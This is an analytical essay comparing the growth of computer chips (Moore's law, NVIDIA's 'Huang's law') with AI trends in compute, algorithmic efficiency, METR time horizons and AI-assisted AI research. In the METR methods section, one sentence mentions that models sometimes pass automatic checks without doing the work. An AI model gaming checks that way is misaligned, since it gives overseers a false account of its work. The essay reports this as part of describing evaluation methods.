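NVIDIA publicises a growth rate known as "Huang's law", after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. It is based on comparing 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 with 4-bit arithmetic in 2024, which gives 1,000-fold growth in eight years, or 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues instead tracked each number format separately across 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025.

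| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 1.4 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 51% | 1.7 years |
| 64-bit arithmetic, chips with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Power | 5% | 15 years |

The 16-bit series uses 32-bit performance for GPUs made before 2016, so it still includes one change of format. Google's TPUs allow a comparison without that change. In Hennessy's slides, their 16-bit performance rises from 46 trillion operations per second in the 2017 version to 2,300 trillion in the seventh version, which Google introduced in 2025. That is also growth of about 63% a year, so AI chips have improved quickly even without shorter number formats.

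The 64-bit figure, which is close to Moore's two years, may be the best guide to what better manufacturing and larger chips can do without much specialisation. Even that trend has reversed since 2022, when NVIDIA's 64-bit performance peaked, because the company gave the chip space to arithmetic on shorter numbers.

**Faster memory.** A chip cannot calculate faster than data arrives. Reading one 32-bit number from ordinary DRAM takes about 640 picojoules, more than 170 times as much as multiplying it. In 2016 NVIDIA began placing stacks of DRAM dies beside the processor and linking them to it with a very wide connection. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that this immediately gave more than double the bandwidth of the previous generation's best GPU. Manufacturers can add more stacks and make them taller, but arithmetic speed has still grown far faster than bandwidth. A language model generating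 text for a single user, one token at a time, must read all its active weights for each token, so this kind of work gains little from more arithmetic units. Stacking also does not shorten the delay before the first data arrives.

**Larger chips and more power.** AI chips can be large partly because they consist of many identical units. The full design of NVIDIA's H100 has 18,432 arithmetic cores, but the company sells it with at most 16,896 switched on, so a chip with some defective cores can still be sold. This avoids much of the yield problem that made large circuits expensive in 1965.

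The power consumption of NVIDIA's top GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. Most of the increase came from using more silicon. The 2025 GPU spreads its 1,100 watts over two dies of 800 square millimetres each, which is about 70 watts per square centimetre, compared with about 100 for the last and fastest Pentium 4. Manufacturers can keep increasing each chip's computing power by adding silicon, but doubling the number of dies roughly doubles both the power consumption and the cost, so computation does not get cheaper.

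TSMC's largest packages now cover 5.5 times the reticle limit. The company plans a version for 2028 that covers 14 times the limit, with room for about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of memory.

Hennessy wrote in January 2026 that the first decade of specialised chips was nearly over and its easy gains "largely harvested". Dally's figures support this for the gains from instructions and, mostly, for those from number formats. Performance rose about fivefold from the H100 of 2022 to Blackwell. Shorter numbers and a second die each doubled it, while the manufacturing process added only about 20%. Dally still sees substantial room for improvement, mainly through more efficient arithmetic and less data movement. His team has found such savings before, but nobody can predict how large future ones will be.

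### Whether Moore's law is over

Huang has said for years that Moore's law has ended, and Dally calls it "largely dead". They mean the gains in speed, power and cost that a new manufacturing process gives chip designers, and on those measures they are right. Hennessy dates the end to about 2012, when general-purpose processors had nearly stopped getting faster. The Shape of Code notes that Intel still promotes the law. Intel defines it by the number of transistors, which has kept growing in the largest products.

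Other claims confuse transistor counts with performance. MUFG says the performance of NVIDIA's chips rose more than 1,000-fold in a decade, compared with the 30-fold that Moore's law would predict. But the 30-fold forecast is for transistors per chip, and much of NVIDIA's gain came from switching to simpler arithmetic.

Moore's 1965 forecast that each component would become much cheaper no longer holds, because density is rising about 7% a year while wafers are getting more expensive. His 1975 forecast may still hold, since it concerned the number of components on the most complex chips, whatever they cost. Ten dies like Blackwell's in one package would have about a trillion transistors. If TSMC delivers such packages in 2028, the count will have risen fivefold in four years, slightly faster than Moore forecast. Whether this meets his forecast depends on whether ten dies in one package count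 as a chip. In 1965 Moore treated connected parts as an alternative to a single chip, writing that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged parts.

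## AI's rates in 2026, taken apart

As with chips, the many growth rates quoted for AI measure different things. Some measure inputs, such as the money and computation that go into a model, and others measure outputs, or what the finished model can do. Inputs are easier to count, but a company can spend ten times as much on a model without making it ten times as useful.

### What goes into training

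Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The rates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
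| Training compute | 5-fold | 5.2 months | Since 2020 |
| Training cost | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | Not given |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 21 months | Since 2023 |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2023 |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | Since 2024 |

Training compute is a product, like the number of components on a chip:

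training compute = money spent × computation per dollar

Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. Spending contributes about 1.8 doublings a year and better chips about 0.6, so spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth. Longer training runs count as spending here because they use the chips for more time.

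The close match is partly luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. The chip figure also averages two different periods. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which collects estimates of efficiency gains, uses a lower hardware figure, about 1.3-fold a year. With that figure, the product is 4.6.

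If developers spent the same amount each year, training compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. Compute would then double every 21 months, or every 32 with the lower hardware figure, instead of every 5.2. At the 21-month rate, it would grow about sevenfold over five years instead of about 3,000-fold.

The same division works for chip sales. If capacity sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024 and performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year, spending on AI chips has grown by about 68% a year. In 2023 performance per dollar hardly changed, so nearly all of that year's sixfold growth in capacity sold must have come from spending. Spending growth therefore slowed after 2023, and faster gains in performance per dollar made up part of the difference.

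Training compute has been growing twice as fast as capacity sold. If both rates continue, and the world's stock of AI chips starts growing as fast as sales, the largest training runs will double their share of that stock every year. Starting from 2% of the world's AI computing capacity, the largest runs would need all of it in less than six years.

Individual sites show a similar gap. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That is 2.5-fold growth in 14 months, while the compute trend requires 6.5-fold growth. Another site may overtake Hyperion, but gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so any rival for early 2028 should already be under construction. Developers can also train for longer, link several sites or use numbers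 with fewer bits.

### Better algorithms

Developers also find ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Researchers measure this by fixing a test score and estimating how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. The first three estimates below come from *Efficiency vs Capability*, converted to yearly factors. The fourth comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

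| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Running freely downloadable models, at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Training the models with the best algorithms | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |

About threefold a year is a reasonable central figure, but the last row is much higher. *A Rosetta Stone* first combines many benchmarks into one capability score, then splits each model's score into two parts:

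capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The constant k is the gain from extra compute alone, which the paper estimates by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. The remainder, b, measures the quality of the algorithms. Suppose tenfold more compute adds 10 points and b rises by 5 points a year. A year of better algorithms is then equivalent to half of a tenfold increase on a log scale, or about 3.2 times the compute. If tenfold more compute adds only 5 points, the same year's progress is equivalent to 10 times the compute. A modest error in k therefore changes the estimate a lot, which helps explain why the range is as wide as 3 to 40.

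*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) breaks the gains down by innovation and accounts for a 3,360-fold improvement over roughly a decade, compared with about 22,000-fold in earlier work. Replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer contributed a factor of about 350, or 72% of the doublings. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed a factor of 3.7, and other changes together a factor of 2.6.

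These gains depend on scale. For models about as good as a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations, all the innovations the paper tested together raised efficiency only 7.9-fold. Moore could treat die area and line width as nearly separate contributors, but better algorithms and more compute can't be separated this way because some algorithms help only in large training runs.

With that reservation, a threefold gain from algorithms gives the following breakdown of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency).

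| Contributor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 46% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.6 | 14% |
| Better algorithms | 3-fold | 1.6 | 40% |
| All three | 16-fold | 4.0 | 100% |

If spending levelled off and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, doubling every 5.6 months instead of every three months. That rate is probably too optimistic, because developers would lose the larger training runs in which new algorithms work best. With the ninefold estimate, algorithms would account for 57% of the doublings.

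### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures output by the length of tasks a model can complete, where length is the time human experts take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes how it estimates the time people need for each task. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who tested the task. According to *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the original study paid people extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours.

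METR then runs the model six times on each task, with tools for writing and running code. Automatic checks score the results, and human reviewers examine suspicious successes, because models sometimes satisfy the check without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a time horizon of two hours and β is 0.8, it should complete 84% of 15-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 16% of 16-hour tasks. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is only 21 minutes.

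A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A 50% chance of success also doesn't apply equally to every task of the same length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

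### From seven months to less than four

In its original study of models from 2019 to early 2025, METR found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Between the end points, the horizon grew 1,500-fold, from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet six years later. That is 10.6 doublings, or one every 6.8 months.

Growth then sped up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The latest figure comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's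 GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Latest, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 48-fold in the 21 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and the November 2026 update. That is 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* had extrapolated from the earlier trend that the horizon would reach week-long tasks by late 2026, and this forecast proved accurate.

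The level is much less certain than these figures suggest. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model completes nearly every task, the few remaining failures determine where the curve crosses 50%. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate the human times for most of them.

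Errors in the human times affect the horizon more than they affect its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon doubles and the ratio between any two stays the same. An error that increases with task length would change the growth rate. This could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

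Successive doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

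This flat stretch cannot explain the fast growth since early 2025, because the leading models had already passed it. It would have made earlier progress look faster than it was, so the real acceleration may be larger than the doubling times suggest.

### What an ECI point means

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among ordinary language models, the best score rose by 6 points a year. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The best score has since risen by 14 points a year.

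The scale has no natural zero, so a model with twice the score is not twice as capable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. That 20-point gap equals 17 months of progress at the faster rate and 40 months at the slower one.

A steady rise in points is also compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. Epoch AI constructed a similar index for mathematics with the formula

chance of a correct answer = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

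Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability, and the parameter a measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Each extra unit of ability multiplies a model's odds of success on a given question by the same factor. METR's curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. If difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, constant growth in ability would therefore appear as a constant doubling time in METR's measure.

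### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | How progress behaves |
|---|---|
| Single line | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
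| Piecewise line | Constant rate, with at most one change |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Speeds up very slowly |
| Quadratic | Rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time greater than one |
| Exponential | Rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Heads for infinity on a finite date |

A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI compared how well the curves predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the error on later models, then added one observation and repeated. Before starting, it chose as its main criterion the average error over the six months after the data used in each fit.

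Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a new record, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day. One held that score constant between records, and the other raised it gradually from one record to the next, which keeps a company from appearing to speed up just because it releases models more often. To check the rankings, Epoch AI removed one model or a tenth of the days at a time and noted how often a different curve ranked first.

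Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated rather than followed a single linear trend since 2023. Across those three, fitting separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The main conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data.

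Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures almost as well. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it can't show whether the rate settled at a new level or was still rising.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not trained models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the rate of progress.

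The test also cannot isolate what made reasoning models improve faster, because developers made several changes within a few months. They let models use more computation per answer, had them write out their reasoning and relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely.

### Whether reinforcement learning gave only a temporary boost

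By early 2026 some forecasters expected the faster rate to end soon. They argued that reinforcement learning had begun as a tiny share of training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than their total budgets. Once it took up a large share, it could grow only as fast as the total. For example, if total compute grows fivefold a year and a developer devotes at most half of it to reinforcement learning, then once reinforcement learning reaches that half, it can grow no more than fivefold a year.

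| Year | Total compute | Reinforcement learning | Share | Growth in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 50-fold |
| 2 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 50% | 25-fold |
| 3 | 12,500 | 6,250 | 50% | 5-fold |

Reinforcement learning grows 1,250-fold in two years, then its growth slows abruptly, although the total budget keeps growing at the same pace. If that growth was driving the faster progress in capabilities, progress should slow too, but models would keep what they had gained. After two years of doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven, time horizons would be about nine times as long as under the older trend, and they would keep that lead even if the older rate returned.

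The arithmetic is sound, but the size of the boost was uncertain. Greenblatt had thought a big increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Developers increased it greatly, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. A smaller boost would mean a smaller slowdown when it ended.

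Results since then allow a rough check of whether progress has returned to the old rate. In mid-January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Seven-month doublings would have raised that to about 16 hours by November 2026, and 3.6-month doublings to 50. METR's November update reported week-long tasks, or about 40 hours, which is much closer to the faster trend. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but if the old rate had fully returned, the new tasks would be overstating the horizon by a factor of about 2.5. Epoch AI's November figures also show the ECI still rising by 14 points a year.

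METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points to a further speed-up. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so this would be a second acceleration, after the one Epoch AI found. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that the rate had not changed apart from a single jump. The case for a second acceleration therefore depends on models Anthropic had not released.

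So the predicted slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, though this does not show the mechanism was wrong. We can't tell from a rising total how much each source contributed. Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow, or its contribution may have faded while another rose. METR attributes most of the latest speed-up to AI systems doing AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that explanation for much of it but thinks reinforcement learning also made progress easier for a given amount of research effort.

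Anthropic gave METR internal data on reinforcement learning and on how it divided its training compute, which are the figures needed to test the argument directly. But the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Easily checked tasks and everyday work

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can with much of programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on those fields, and the three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's test consist largely of tasks from them. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

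METR's tasks have the same bias, because they are self-contained and most have clear criteria for success. METR later found exponential growth in other fields too, but from very different starting levels. Models also did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. The human times are for people new to the project, so someone who already knows the code might finish one of METR's two-hour tasks much faster.

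In the November update, METR added tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had improved somewhat at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to calculate a growth rate.

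OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often coding agents completed OpenAI staff's research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows are rough estimates from fitting a curve like METR's to those rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
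| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's, and is far below a working week. The implied 80% horizon barely changed, but it is the least reliable number in the table because it lies well outside the range of the data.

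In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from similar data that METR's trend greatly exaggerates what AI can do in real work. Naam puts the time horizons at 80% success at about nine minutes for Google's models and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Estimates for the same models based on their ECI scores and METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

The difference in level is probably real, but its size depends on the choice of 80% as the success rate. Naam discusses the objection that some requests at work may be impossible. If 15% of them are, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. That would cut the 80% horizon from 21 minutes to less than four for the model with a two-hour horizon in the earlier example. Automatic benchmarks avoid most of this problem because their designers can remove tasks that nobody can complete.

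## What the slowdown in chips implies for AI's rates

In 1975 Moore forecast slower growth because circuit and device cleverness, the largest contributor to component counts, had little room left. AI's growth rates are also products of several contributors, so the same reasoning suggests that they will fall too. The argument has three premises:

1. A young technology's growth rate, in doublings per year, is the sum of its contributors' rates.
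2. At least one of the fast contributors is finite, because it consists of removing waste or catching up with what was already possible.
3. No new contributor of similar size replaces it.

If all three premises hold, growth eventually slows to the combined rate of the contributors that remain. The first is arithmetic. The second is plausible for AI, since developers can switch from older networks to transformers only once, and spending cannot grow several-fold a year for long. The third is the weakest. In the mid-1980s, for example, better processor designs roughly doubled the growth rate of single-processor performance, and reasoning models gave AI a similar boost in 2024.

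People who compare AI with Moore's law usually draw the opposite conclusion. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents* says the exponential growth in METR's time horizons "seems robust". Extending the seven-month doubling time, it projects that agents will complete tasks of a working day in 2027, a working week in 2028 and a working month (167 hours) in 2029. Agents could already complete tasks of more than 14 hours when AI Digest last updated the page in March 2026, so those dates were too late. AI Digest adds that if horizons keep doubling every four months, agents might complete month-long tasks in 2027. NVIDIA's term "Huang's law", modelled on Moore's law, also suggests that AI chips have continued the trend at a faster rate.

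*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a guide for policymakers, recommends watching the slope of METR's curve more than its current level. But the slope would change if one of the factors driving progress ran out. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) come closer to Moore's reasoning in 1975. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, they expected training compute and human labour to grow more slowly, and AI progress to slow as a result, before counting any help from AI in doing the research.

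### How well the history of chips supports the argument

The picture of one trend slowing in stages is partly artificial, because the stages involved different measures. The 1975 slowdown was in the number of components on the most complex chips, while the one in the mid-2000s was in clock speed and power. Component counts in the largest chips kept doubling about every two years while clock speeds stalled. Some rates also rose. In the mid-1990s, for example, new process generations began to arrive every two years instead of every three. Anyone who concluded from the 1975 slowdown that rates only fall as a technology matures would have been wrong about the following decades.

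Single-processor performance is a closer match for AI benchmarks than component counts are, because it measures what a processor can do. Its growth slowed in stages after 2003, but only after speeding up and staying at the higher rate for more than 15 years. This supports the claim that contributors to growth run out, but gives no reason to expect them to run out soon.

Chips are also a single case, chosen with hindsight. Moore's law is famous because it lasted unusually long, so it may make exponential trends look more durable than they are. Choosing chips because their progress slowed has the opposite effect. Farmer and Lafond's broader study of 53 technologies suggests that steady growth was a workable assumption for many of them, but a poor guide to the size of forecast errors.

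Component counts are an input to computing, while time horizons measure what AI systems can do, so the two need not slow together. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) points out that long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but they can build different parts of a month-long project at the same time. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an AI system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size. Its time horizon would then rise sharply even if none of the factors behind AI progress had grown faster.

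According to the same post, this probably would not fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Still, it is a reason time horizons could keep growing quickly while inputs slowed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a related weakness in forecasts based on time horizons. People strongly disagree about how much the trend should speed up as effective compute grows, and it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be long enough for a company to do without human programmers.

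### What halving a rate does to a forecast

Suppose the argument is right and AI's rate halves, as Moore expected for chips. The time needed to reach a threshold is

time = log₂(target ÷ current level) × doubling time

A cautious starting point is 16 hours, the longest horizon METR considered reliable in May 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings away.

| From a 16-hour horizon to | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
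|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 11 months |
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 27 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 56 months |

If the rate of progress halves, AI still reaches a time horizon of one working month, but the wait doubles. If the slowdown begins after six months, AI reaches that horizon after 21 months. Counting instead from the 40-hour horizon of November 2026, a working month is about seven months away at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and 15 months away if progress runs at half that rate. The slowdown moves the date from the middle of 2027 to early 2028.

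A slowdown can be much worse, as it was for clock speeds. Going from 3.8 gigahertz to 30 would have taken about six years at the 1990s growth rate of 40% a year, but would take more than 80 years at the rate since 2004.

Whether growth slows or nearly stops depends on how much of it the failing contributor supplied and whether that failure blocks the other contributors. In chips, transistors kept getting faster, but heat prevented designers from using the extra speed. In AI, if spending alone stopped growing, effective compute would double every 5.6 months instead of every three, so its growth rate would fall by almost half. Growth would nearly stop only if an obstacle made both extra compute and better algorithms much less useful. AI has no widely accepted equivalent of the thermal voltage, which chip engineers had recognised as an obstacle 30 years before clock speeds stalled.

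### AI systems that speed up AI research

The main argument against expecting a similar slowdown in AI is that AI now does part of the research that improves AI, so progress can speed up further progress. Engineers also used computers to design chips, but people still had to do most of the research.

Each discovery tends to make the next one harder, but better AI adds research effort. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months, and each further doubling needs 40% more research effort than the last.

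| Research effort after each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 6 months | 8.4 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Rises by 40% | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rises by 60% | 6 months | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

So the rate can fall, hold steady or rise, depending on whether AI adds effort faster than the problems get harder.

The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why the pace of progress had roughly doubled. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered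 more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, measured in doublings, the factor would be about the same (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November 2026 below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

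All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
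|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

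The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the data comes from one company, and METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecasts. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when it includes other developers' models. If AI accounts for 80% of each figure, its effect could be from 1.1-fold, which would mean little feedback, to 2.3-fold, or 1.3-fold with the other developers included.

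In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. Each model directed a separate coding agent through eight open-ended AI research tasks, with up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU per attempt. They recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the leading models, this efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the models' final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

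Both findings can be true because progress on a task usually slows over time. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model with scores about 5% higher than the expert's at every point would match the expert's final score in 20 hours, making it twice as efficient. Near the expert's level, a small improvement in quality can therefore produce a large gain in measured efficiency, which may explain part of the acceleration.

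Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions by how new their methods were and found no component that was not already in the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may simply reward combining known methods skilfully. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas, since the models have so far improved mainly at tuning and adapting existing ones. This resembles Moore's argument about cleverness, applied to research skill.

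The tasks also give quick, clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell to 49% and 40% of its usual level. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Both models lost a similar proportion of their efficiency, so the test suggests that performance is lower on messier problems but gives no sign that progress is slower.

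The AI Futures Project's model gives a 51% chance that better research judgment alone could sustain ever faster progress. Putting the three-month doubling time into the model raises that chance to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that research judgment improves as quickly in large industrial projects as in small tasks on one GPU.

### Forecasters who expected too little

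Recent forecasts underestimated AI progress, which is another reason to doubt an early slowdown. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The table adds the January 2026 forecast from Planned Obsolescence to Todd's examples.

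| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 50% success | 24 hours by the end of 2026 (Planned Obsolescence) | About 40 hours by November 2026 |
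| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
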